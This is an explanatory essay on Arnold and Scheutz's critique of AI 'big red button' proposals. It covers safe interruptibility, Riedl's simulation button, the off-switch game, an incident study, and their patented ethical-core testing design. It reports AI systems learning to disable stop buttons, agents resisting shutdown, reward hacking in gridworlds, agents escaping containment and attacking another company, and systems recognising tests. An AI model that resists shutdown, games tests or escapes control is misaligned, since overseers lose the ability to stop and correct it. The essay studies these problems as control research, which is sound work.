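# Arnold and Scheutz's argument that a "big red button" for AI comes too late

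## The stop-button proposals that the paper answers

*The “big red button” is too late* (2018), by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, was published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. It discusses the "big red button", a means for a human to halt an AI system or take control of it. Arnold and Scheutz argue that such a button, even one the system never learns to resist, doesn't settle how anyone would know when to press it, and that people may press it only after the damage is done. They prefer systems whose behavior people can predict from the design. For systems too opaque for that, they propose an "ethical core", a hidden layer that keeps testing a copy of the system in simulation.

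The paper answers three proposals, all first published in 2016, and all three come out of a branch of machine learning called reinforcement learning.

### Why a learner might avoid its own off-switch

In reinforcement learning, a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, such as ten points for stacking a box or minus one for a wasted step. The agent uses these numbers to build a policy, a rule that gives an action, or odds over several actions, for each situation. Training favours the policy with the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, a point one step away counts half, and a point two steps away counts a quarter.

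An agent earns no reward while it is switched off, and that alone can lead it to learn to disable its stop button. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe a robot that tries random actions as it learns and, in one trial, destroys its stop button by chance. Nobody can interrupt that trial, so it runs longer and the robot earns more reward. The learning algorithm attributes the extra reward to the destruction of the button, and from then on the robot prefers courses of action that include it.

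The obvious remedies don't work well. If the designers switch off learning whenever someone presses the button, the robot still learns that a broken button is better, because trials with a broken button last longer and earn more reward. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors fails for a similar reason, since the robot can learn that certain movements precede more reward without knowing that a button exists. Compensating the robot with reward for each stop is hard to calibrate, because too little changes nothing and too much teaches the robot to get itself stopped.

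In 2016, AI resistance to shutdown was largely a thought experiment. Researchers now test language-model agents for it, though the cause may differ from the one imagined then. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a task already under way. The reasons agents gave for continuing included the task's priority and doubts about the authority behind the request.

### Safe interruptibility

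Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute formalized the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their opening example is a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it brings a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a human has to shut it down quickly and bring it in, so it gets no reward for that trip. The learning algorithm treats these shutdowns as part of what happens outside, so the robot becomes biased towards staying in and sorting, the less important task, without having touched any button.

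Newspapers called this work "Google's big red button". El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues described that label as misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), because anyone can install a kill switch, and the difficulty is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

Orseau and Armstrong start by moving the interruption out of the environment and into the agent's own behaviour. When the button goes down, the agent's observations stay as they are, and a different policy takes over its actions for a while, as if the agent had picked those actions itself. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

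- The initiation function, *I*, takes the history of actions and observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption is due. The robot might be at the edge of a cliff, or an operator might have sent a signal.
- The bound θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that an interruption takes effect. It can change from step to step.
- The interruption policy fixes what the agent does in the meantime, such as standing still or backing away from the cliff.

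At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × *I*, and its own policy the rest of the time.

The bound is needed, even though people want a stop button to work every time, because an agent that was always interrupted in some situation would never try its own actions there and so could never learn what they are worth. θ therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* counts time steps and *c* is a constant no greater than 1. This schedule rises so slowly that, with *c* at 1, about one press in fourteen would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but leaves the agent less room to explore. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

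A policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 under which the agent, despite the interruptions, comes to choose actions as good as those of the best policy for a world without interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was also an associate, described a safely interruptible agent as one that acts as though it will never be interrupted again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the button or seek it out.

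An example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 shows how an ordinary learner goes wrong. In the starting state, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *a* gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a second state, where *a* gives 1 again. Interruptions happen only in the second state, and they force the agent to take *b*, which gives 0 there.

Without interruptions, always taking *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. Staying put with *b* is worth 0.9 times that, or 1.8, so *a* is better. When θ reaches 0.5, the agent gets the second step's point at most half the time, so that step adds at most 0.25 instead of 0.5. Even if the agent got every later point, the total would be 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, less than the 1.8 from *b*. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the world therefore switches to *b*. It never enters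 the second state again, so it is never interrupted again. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best policy without interruptions, and more training does not remove the difference.

Whether a real algorithm falls into this trap depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step they nudge the relevant entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. For "what comes next", Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it:

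reward + γ × max *Q*(next state, any action)

Here γ is the discount factor and *Q* the table. Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes:

reward + γ × *Q*(next state, action taken)

An interruption changes the action the agent takes but not the best action available. Q-learning therefore still values *a* at 2 and is safely interruptible without modification, provided the agent can still try every action in every state repeatedly. Sarsa includes the forced zeros in its estimates, so it ends up valuing *b* more highly. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a small change. Its update draws the next action from the agent's own uninterrupted policy, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else.

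They also prove a weaker form of the property, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time. This proof is for an idealised agent that no real computer could run and that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They offer it in reply to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. They do not settle whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can always be repaired. They assume throughout that the designers have already written a correct reward function for the task.

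The guarantee also covers only one learner at a time. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he does not dare brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, which deters Adam from using his button even though it still works. They show that separate learners can regain a version of safe interruptibility if they can detect interruptions and drop the affected experiences from their training data.

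An agent can score well on a test of safe interruptibility because it misunderstands the test. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid in which the way to the goal passes through a cell that stops the agent half the time. The agent can disable the stopping by taking a detour over a button, but a safely interruptible agent ignores the button. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version to four language models. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, around the estimated maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked straight into it, and concluded when everything stopped that it must have picked the item up.

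### A button that leads into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison change what the button does rather than the learning rule. Pressing the button cuts the agent off from its sensors and feeds it data from a virtual copy of its surroundings. Its motor commands now control a virtual body, so it continues its task and keeps receiving reward. Meanwhile, the real robot halts and the operator steers it out of danger by remote control. The agent loses no reward, so it has nothing to learn about the button. Arnold and Scheutz cite the version of this idea that Riedl put on a project page in 2016.

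The simulation has to match reality closely in difficulty as well as appearance. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may associate the button with worse results, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted.

Returning the robot to its work is tricky because the operator may have parked it far away, and the walk back brings no reward. Riedl and Harrison therefore split the agent into two copies when the operator releases the button. One copy, with its learning frozen, drives the real robot back to work. The other stays in the simulation, where it keeps learning and collecting reward. Once the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the program deletes the copy that drove it there, and the copy from the simulation takes over.

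They tried this in a grid world with a Q-learning agent. The agent gets 10 points for each step in a goal cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. It trains for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. A simulated human walks a fixed loop and sometimes presses a button along the way, which sends the agent in a random direction. The agent can also go to the button and disable it.

| Condition | Reward per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
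|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, simulation button | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation button without the two-copy return | 9,758 | No |
| As in the row above, with the button moved one cell and the penalty of 1 point removed | 9,970 | Yes, every time |

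An agent that learns to disable the ordinary button loses only 22 points per trial by doing so, while an agent that tolerates interruptions loses more than 4,300. An agent that was first interrupted after training tolerated interruptions only because it had never had the chance to learn to avoid them.

With the simulation button, the score returns to the maximum, but it counts reward as the agent registers it. The real robot spent 263 steps of the trial away from the goal cell, and a score based on its actual position would be roughly 7,100. The method is meant to create this gap. The last two rows show why the return procedure matters. Without it, the agent loses a little reward after each release, and when the layout and scoring were changed slightly, it disabled the button every time. The full procedure prevented this in the altered grid too.

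All this evidence comes from a very simple world. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that a Q-learning agent could never learn to disable the button, and they say the method offers no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own circuits or code.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a reason why a machine would leave its off-switch alone. Their robot is meant to serve a human's interests but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The advantage of waiting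 shrinks if the robot is surer of its objective or the human is less reliable, and they concede that a driverless car should not let a toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's interests.

### What would count as a reason to press

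All three proposals ask how to keep the button usable, and none tries to specify which conduct should trigger it. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the trigger is the function *I*, and their definition requires good behaviour under every possible *I*. This makes the theorem strong but doesn't help an operator choose *I*. The simulated human in Riedl and Harrison's grid presses the button because the route happens to cross it, whatever the agent is doing. The off-switch game comes closest to specifying a trigger, since the human presses when the proposed action would harm her interests, but the model assumes she can tell, with some noise, when that is the case.

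Arnold and Scheutz complain that what the system does to merit a press of the button is "largely left to the imagination". That is a fair description of the three papers, though they were written to address a different problem. Recent guidance leaves much the same gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles and asks developers to build shutdown mechanisms that an agent cannot tamper with, but leaves the organisations that deploy agents to set their own thresholds for intervening.

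## Why a button comes too late, and how the argument was received

Arnold and Scheutz accept, for the sake of argument, that the button proposals do what they promise. Their objection concerns what has to happen before anyone presses. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Suppose the button works, and the system never learns to avoid it or disable it.
2. To press it at the right moment, someone still has to notice that the system is doing something wrong, or is about to.
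3. If the system has already started, some harm may get through before the press.
4. If it hasn't started, someone has to predict what it will do, and the button gives no help with that.
5. Much of the harm that AI systems cause never looks like an emergency, so nobody would think of pressing at all.

Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a button should be "just one form of back-up". This is milder than the paper's title, because a back-up can be worth having even if it often comes too late to prevent the first damage. They object to the idea that a good button would be enough.

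### Granting that the button works

Arnold and Scheutz's opening assumption that the button would work reliably is generous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews tests since 2025 in which some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. If buttons are less reliable than Arnold and Scheutz suppose, other safeguards are needed even more.

Even a perfect button has a drawback. Arnold and Scheutz ask what would keep a system from repeatedly returning to the point at which someone interrupted it. By design, nothing keeps a safely interruptible learner from doing so. This is harmless in Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, where going outside is the right policy. But if the operator pressed the button because the robot was misbehaving, the robot will go back to misbehaving, and someone has to change its reward function or retrain it. The button gives people time to make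 that repair but doesn't show them what needs repairing.

### Noticing, predicting and deciding

Arnold and Scheutz ask whether an operator deciding to press the button would understand how the system learns and decides, or would have to infer everything from its behaviour at that moment. They also ask how large a risk would justify a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong never denied that these questions matter. Their theorem takes detection, by a person or an automatic detector, as given, so the criticism shows that the proposal is incomplete, but the theorem still holds.

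Even large-scale misconduct can be hard to detect. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way onto the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI, the company best placed to halt the agents, didn't know it had a reason to until it traced the intrusion to them four days later.

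Noticing a danger also does not guarantee that anyone will press the button. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Trained people hesitate too. Pilots break off only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. The argument in the 2018 paper omits this step between seeing a danger and acting on it. Including it would strengthen the case against relying on a button, but it would also mean that better detection is only part of the remedy, unless the detector can trigger the stop itself.

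Whether pressing the button after a violation is "too late" depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. A firewall that starts letting in a few bad packets may do little damage in ten minutes, while an agent can delete a company's files in seconds. Arnold and Scheutz don't draw this distinction. Their claim that some harm happens before the button is pressed is plausible for many violations, but it doesn't follow that most of the harm happens by then.

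The claim about prediction is true of a button alone, but it is less fair to the off-switch game, where the human can press before anything has happened if she can judge the proposed action. Something simpler than a full account of the system's ethics may also give warning. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), which Perez cites, Dhodapkar and Pishori studied AI agents that drift into a violation through individually sensible steps. A monitor caught 94.7 per cent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. Arnold and Scheutz would rightly insist that such a monitor is an addition to the button, but it is a modest one.

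### Harm that never looks like an emergency

A system can pick up prejudices from its training long before it does anything that would make an operator want to shut it off. Arnold and Scheutz add that politeness doesn't prove a system is behaving well, because a system trained on reward might use the etiquette it has learned to get more reward.

Arnold and Scheutz's main real example is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its emissions deception affected 11 million diesel cars. The company's engineers had found that accelerator use revealed when a car was undergoing an emissions test, and they programmed the engine to pollute less during tests. The cars drove normally, so drivers had no reason to stop. Arnold and Scheutz argue that such a case calls for finding and correcting the particular flaw, and that switching the whole system off may be irrelevant.

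In the Volkswagen case, people designed the cheating, and two of those involved went to prison. The cars learned nothing. Perez uses the same scandal to contrast regulated people, who have always schemed, with machines, which until recently did not. The case shows that serious harm can go undetected when a machine operates normally and passes a test, but it isn't evidence that a learning system would discover such a trick on its own.

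Arnold and Scheutz illustrate that possibility with an imagined self-driving car that keeps learning on the road and is rewarded for arriving quickly. A classifier in its software recognises pedestrians waiting at junctions, and the car slows down each time. Further learning could weaken the classifier until the car no longer registers people who are standing still. The car would then stop treating them as a safety concern, so it would drive through junctions faster and arrive sooner on average, without ever interfering with its off-switch.

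This only works if the car keeps adjusting its perception after it leaves the factory and the reward for speed influences that adjustment. A reward that fully counted the danger to pedestrians would discourage the change, and Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward. But if the car calculates that danger from its own classifier's output, it won't register the loss when the classifier fails to detect pedestrians. A passenger might press the button when the car first races past someone at the kerb, but its earlier behaviour may not have shown that the classifier was failing.

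### What the paper asks for instead

From these cases Arnold and Scheutz draw three demands that they say the button proposals leave unmet.

The first is anticipation. A safety test should represent the system's actual situation, predict what the system will do in it, and compare that prediction with what the system ought to do.

The system must also be unable to tamper with its principles or the concepts they depend on. Suppose a household robot earns reward for cleaning, and a child's pain gets in the way. The robot must not be able to revise what counts as a child, as pain or as a justified exception. Some exceptions are justified, such as causing pain by carrying a child with a broken leg to the doctor, but the authority to change the rules should lie outside the robot. The system should also be unable to tamper with the test, recognise it or prepare for it.

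Finally, Arnold and Scheutz argue that testing should continue throughout the system's working life, without waiting for an incident serious enough to justify a shutdown. If a system explains its decisions to people, the reasons it gives should also be part of the computation that produced those decisions.

The ban on tampering has a drawback that the paper hardly discusses. A car that cannot unlearn its concept of a pedestrian also cannot improve that concept from experience unless someone outside approves the change. The more a system learns while operating, the more of these approvals it will need.

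### What recorded incidents show

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how often anything stops a harmful AI system. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003 as of May 2026. After Perez developed the coding questions on 80 of these incidents, two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance and settled the hard cases personally.

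AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped most of the other 241. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest equivalent to a big red button, stopped only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system with existing means and powers but didn't. Perez divided the other 632, where a stop was also possible, by what was missing: either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use or require an existing means, or someone would first have had to build the technology.

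| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that act on their own over several steps | 5 | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the four above it because it sorts the same incidents by how independently the system acted. Besides accidents with machines, the physical harms include cases involving chatbots and similar systems. These account for 18 of the 51 cases with missing technology, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

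These numbers come from a catalogue of things that went wrong, which will under-report dangers that somebody quietly stopped. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen because they were hard or serious, and found that 5 needed correction. The main split also depends on a coding rule that counts deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, although, according to the coding instructions, nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Giving more weight to that limitation would move many cases into the technology column.

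Some cases in the study fit the charge that a button comes too late. The 80 per cent figure for systems that nobody stopped includes some that were stopped late, because Perez does not count a withdrawal after a completed harm as a stop. When a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident was still recorded as one of the 972 with no stop. Several of the recorded stops were also late. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, and US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

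The 506 cases of missing authority suggest a different diagnosis. COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, stayed in use in American courts for years after journalists had documented its racial skew and defendants had challenged it. People had detected the problem, but no institution had the job of suspending the program. Arnold and Scheutz mention a similar case but don't draw this lesson from it. In 2016 a cyclists' group in San Francisco warned that Uber's self-driving cars made dangerous right turns. Uber had this warning and still refused to take the cars off the road, so an earlier one would not have helped.

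Their argument fits better where machines act physically or on their own. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez classes this as missing technology because the hazard detection that could have triggered a stop did not yet exist, which is the gap Arnold and Scheutz describe. The evidence for such systems is thin, at 35 cases, but the button proposals were meant for systems of this kind. Resistance to being stopped, the problem those proposals were meant to solve, appears in only two of the 1,213 incidents.

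### Stop buttons in law and at OpenAI

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and policing. Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. The Act also requires an organisation using such a system to suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. That duty presupposes the detection that Arnold and Scheutz say is missing. One of the Act's introductory recitals comes closer to their demands by calling for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

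OpenAI has gone further in combining a button with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which its research models run and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works alongside systems that monitor for misaligned behaviour, and if Control Room itself goes down, model output stops. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. These tests cover the barriers around a model, whereas Arnold and Scheutz want to test what the system itself would choose to do.

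The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. In an incident on 20 September 2026, a research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection worked but the button failed, which is the reverse of what the 2018 paper assumes. If the person had decided to stop the run on seeing the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes, nearly all of them spent noticing the problem.

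### Reception

The paper appears to have received little direct discussion. Perez's recent review of research on shutdown and human oversight, for example, covers Orseau and Armstrong, and later theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley on why an agent might interfere with its shutdown button. It does not cover Arnold and Scheutz, even though Perez builds the analysis around four questions that include theirs about what evidence should justify a stop.

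Arnold and Scheutz look for the answer in the design of the system and say that their proposal includes no institutional recommendations. Perez, by contrast, treats stopping as a matter of law and institutions as much as engineering, and argues that improving the ethics of AI systems cannot by itself contain the risks they create.

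## Verification as the ideal and the ethical core as second best

The ethical core, the "alternative model" to the button in the subtitle of the 2018 paper, is Arnold and Scheutz's second choice. They would prefer systems that people can verify, and they call the core's development "not an unqualified endorsement."

### Verification

In computer science, verification usually means a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Arnold and Scheutz use the word more broadly, for a transparent set of principles, rules, inferences and plans from which someone could predict what a system will do in a given situation. Robots in Scheutz's laboratory follow a simple rule of this kind. According to the April 2024 Tufts Now article *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, they give people different levels of access and accept new facts only from people with trusted status. Anyone who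 knows this rule can predict that a robot will not believe a stranger who tells it that some pills belong in another room.

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) defended verification against a rival standard. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and the moral version applies the same idea to moral behaviour. They consider this insufficient for judging an autonomous system. A system could give the answers a decent person would give, but reach them in a way that produces a quite different result next time.

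A year later, in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes people's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Such a function assigns numbers to outcomes, so it doesn't contain a norm that the system could cite to someone who objects. They argued that people and AI systems need explicit norms even for basic coordination, and recommended a hybrid of learning and written rules. In a care robot, for example, a trained network might detect that a patient is in pain, while a rule limits what the robot may do about it.

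Research on such hybrids continues. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes work that combines reinforcement learning with the precision of logic, so that agents follow social, legal and ethical norms as well as safety constraints. A self-driving car might avoid every collision and still drive so oddly or rudely that human drivers react dangerously.

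Arnold and Scheutz borrow two terms from the philosopher James Moor to describe the systems they prefer. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them, so it can justify its choices in words even when the principles conflict. An implicit ethical agent acts in line with ethical principles without representing them. For example, a lift that cannot move while its doors are open protects its passengers, though it has no concept of a passenger. This is good enough for a lift, which doesn't learn. An implicit agent that learns may drift from the behaviour its designers intended, and it has no stated principle to check the change against.

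### Rules that nobody has written down

One objection to verification is that it needs rules someone can write down. Scheutz told Tufts Now that social norms "are not written down". His example was opening an umbrella over his head in a meeting, which would clearly break a norm without violating anyone's values. He suggests starting with the law and broad principles, such as not killing, not stealing and being polite, then adapting them to the culture and learning local norms.

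This answer makes only part of the system verifiable. Someone could check that a robot always obeys its rule against stealing, but couldn't predict from the design what it will learn about politeness in a particular hospital. Even a fixed rule depends on learned perception. A rule that protects pedestrians won't help if the car's classifier has stopped recognising them, which is the failure Arnold and Scheutz imagine. Verifying a hybrid system can therefore show what it will do given what it perceives, but not whether it perceives correctly.

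Arnold and Scheutz don't expect most systems to get even that far. They think no one can prescribe an architecture that every designer would follow, much as no one can stop hackers from writing more powerful viruses. So they plan for the extreme case of a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs a tester can observe but whose inner workings are unknown.

Arnold and Scheutz's prediction has held up well, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks whose developers cannot tell from the design what rules the systems follow. Their reason for it is less convincing. Hackers work outside the law, whereas aircraft manufacturers already follow design rules set by regulators. If nobody can make designers adopt a particular architecture, it is also unclear who would make them install an ethical core. The core does require less of them, because the AI software can run on top of it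 unchanged. A hospital could in principle require a robot to have one even if the manufacturer keeps the robot's design secret.

### How the ethical core works

The AI system runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software outside it can pause, save and copy. The ethical core sits beneath the virtual machine, with only a minimal operating system between it and the hardware. It has no access to the AI's internal workings, but it can intercept signals from sensors, such as cameras, and commands to actuators, such as motors. Arnold and Scheutz intend this position to keep the core out of the AI's reach, however well the AI learns.

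The core has four parts:

- The simulation environment supplies artificial sensor data that the AI should be unable to tell from the real thing. A simulated web server can be fairly simple, while a simulated disaster area has to be complex. Arnold and Scheutz say that game engines are already realistic enough to test some robots completely before they enter the real world.
- The scenario generator produces morally charged situations together with their correct responses. It resembles a story-writing program. Each principle has its own story segments, and the generator combines them so that the AI must apply several principles to pass. It needs enough stories to avoid repeating itself during the AI's lifetime.
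- The minimal shutdown system can read the sensors and operate the actuators well enough to bring the machine into a state where it is safe to switch off.
- The connections let the core reroute sensor and actuator signals, and save, copy, start and stop virtual machines.

The scenario generator relies on what Arnold and Scheutz call a computational asymmetry. They claim that a program can easily construct a situation and its solution from a set of ethical rules, and can easily check an answer, but that finding the solution from perceptions alone is hard. The generator therefore needs written rules too, so the objection to verification also applies to the ethical core. But the generator needs fewer rules than verification does, because they only have to determine the right answer in the scenarios it creates.

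A test proceeds as follows:

1. While the AI system is working normally, the core starts a test at a random time.
2. The core adjusts the simulation until it produces the same sensor readings as the real surroundings for a brief period. This may take a while, and it limits when tests can happen.
3. Once the readings match, the core saves an image of the AI system and starts a copy, the clone, in a second virtual machine. The clone's sensors and actuators are connected to the simulation.
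4. The original continues its work. Meanwhile, the generator introduces a story into the simulation, and the core compares the clone's actions with the correct response.
5. If the clone passes, the core shuts it down and the original carries on until the next test.
6. If the clone fails, the core shuts down both. It can stop the clone immediately, but the original may be in the middle of something. The shutdown system first takes in the current sensor and actuator readings. When it is ready, the core freezes the original, and the shutdown system takes over the machine, much as a human pilot takes over from an autopilot.

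Engineers can keep the saved images and study how the system changed. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour, though they think the test sets "a very high bar".

Switching the original robot into the simulation would be simpler than copying it. Arnold and Scheutz reject this because real-world events might require a response during the test, and a robot that couldn't respond might cause considerable harm. The core would also have to match the simulation to the real world again before switching the robot back. It would then have to erase everything the robot had learned during the test, since the robot could eventually learn to recognise tests from any leftover memories.

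Testing a clone avoids these problems. The original also never experiences the act that led to the shutdown, which took place only in the simulation, so it has no chance to learn which behaviour to hide. However, a system that may be dangerous keeps operating while the test runs.

### A rescue robot and a firewall

Arnold and Scheutz imagine a rescue robot that searches for wounded people after an earthquake. Its objective is to report the locations of as many of them as possible, and it adapts its behaviour to do better. The robot can improve its performance by injuring healthy survivors, because each one becomes another casualty to report.

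Arnold and Scheutz only outline the case, but a test might run as follows. Suppose the robot has acquired this habit and is crossing a square full of rubble when the core starts a test. The core builds a simulated square and copies the robot's software once the simulated camera shows the same view as the real one. The clone continues across the simulated square, and the scenario generator makes a healthy woman walk out of a doorway. The correct response is to leave her unharmed and keep searching, but the clone swings its simulated arm at her. The core records a failure and stops the clone.

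By now the real robot may be carrying an injured man. The shutdown system takes control, makes the robot put him down gently and then switches it off. Engineers can use the saved image to look for the cause, which in this case is an objective that counts reports of wounded people regardless of how they were wounded.

Whether the test comes in time depends on how the robot acquired the habit. If it learned purely by trial and error in the field, it must already have injured someone to discover that doing so is rewarded, so the core could protect later victims but not the first. Arnold and Scheutz note that existing planning systems can easily produce the same behaviour. A planner works out the consequences of its actions in advance, so a test could catch it before it has hurt anyone. In both cases, the scenario has to include a healthy person, or the clone will have no chance to show the habit.

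Their other example is an AI-run firewall that protects a web server and learns to recognise new attacks. Suppose it starts letting through certain packets (units of network data) that give an attacker access to sensitive information. The core could generate many kinds of packets, simulate attacks on a clone and check whether it rejects what it should. This works only if the core generates the kind of packet that the firewall wrongly accepts. The core is better suited to this case than to the rescue robot, since the simulation is simpler and the right answer is usually clear. The case also involves little ethics and resembles the ordinary security practice of attacking one's own system to find weaknesses.

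### Using simulation to predict behaviour

The ethical core and Riedl's button both put an AI system into a simulation without its knowledge, but for different purposes. With Riedl's button, a human has already decided to intervene, and the simulation prevents the system from learning to resist. In Arnold and Scheutz's design, the simulation comes before any decision to intervene and predicts what the system would do. No human presses anything, so the system has no external button to disable. A failed test also provides the reason for stopping the system, which the button proposals leave open.

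The ethical core still contains an off-switch, which it operates automatically. People make the important judgements earlier, when they decide which principles to test and which responses count as correct.

Arnold and Scheutz say that a simulation meant for prediction does not have to reproduce every detail, as long as it shows how the system makes decisions. This is hard to reconcile with their requirement that the clone be unable to tell the simulation from reality, because a missing detail could reveal to the clone that it is in a simulation.

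Arnold and Scheutz call the design a sketch and report no implementation or experiment, so no test results support their concluding remark that the approach "at least proves reliable."

### The patent

Scheutz and Arnold first applied for a patent on the idea in October 2017, before the paper appeared. The United States granted the patent, *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior*, on 2 January 2024 as number 11,861,511. It belongs to the Trustees of Tufts College.

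The patent has 18 claims, the clauses that define what it legally protects. Claim 1 covers testing a clone from a layer between the hardware and the virtual machine, including what happens after a pass or a failure. Claim 13 covers a device that runs such a test.

Claim 15 describes a procedure that isn't in the paper. After a system has learned from experience, the core captures a command before the system can carry it out. A clone executes the command in a simulation, and the core lets the real system proceed only if the result passes a test. This could stop a harmful act before it happens, whereas the paper's test samples the system's behaviour from time to time. But the command has to wait for the simulation, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 14 metres for every second of delay.

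*Systems And Methods For Ensuring Safe, Norm-conforming And Ethical Behavior* (Scheutz and Arnold, 2020), the published patent application, also included a claim to a method for overriding an AI system from beneath its virtual machine without any ethical test. This claim would have covered something close to a big red button in the hardware, but it was left out of the granted claims.

The application also deals with the risk that the original causes harm during a test. The core can simulate an intermittent sensor or actuator fault, which slows the original down until the test is over. To avoid a noticeable pause during cloning, the core can copy parts of the memory only when the original is about to change them.

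Other variations in the patent make the test less rigid. The core can score the system from 1 to 10 instead of only passing or failing it. In one example, 5 or below is a fail, 8 or above is a pass, and a system in between goes on probation with more frequent tests. After a failure, the core can load an earlier version that passed or hand control to a human. The core can also test the original system directly if the test takes no more than a second or two and the system retains little information about its surroundings.

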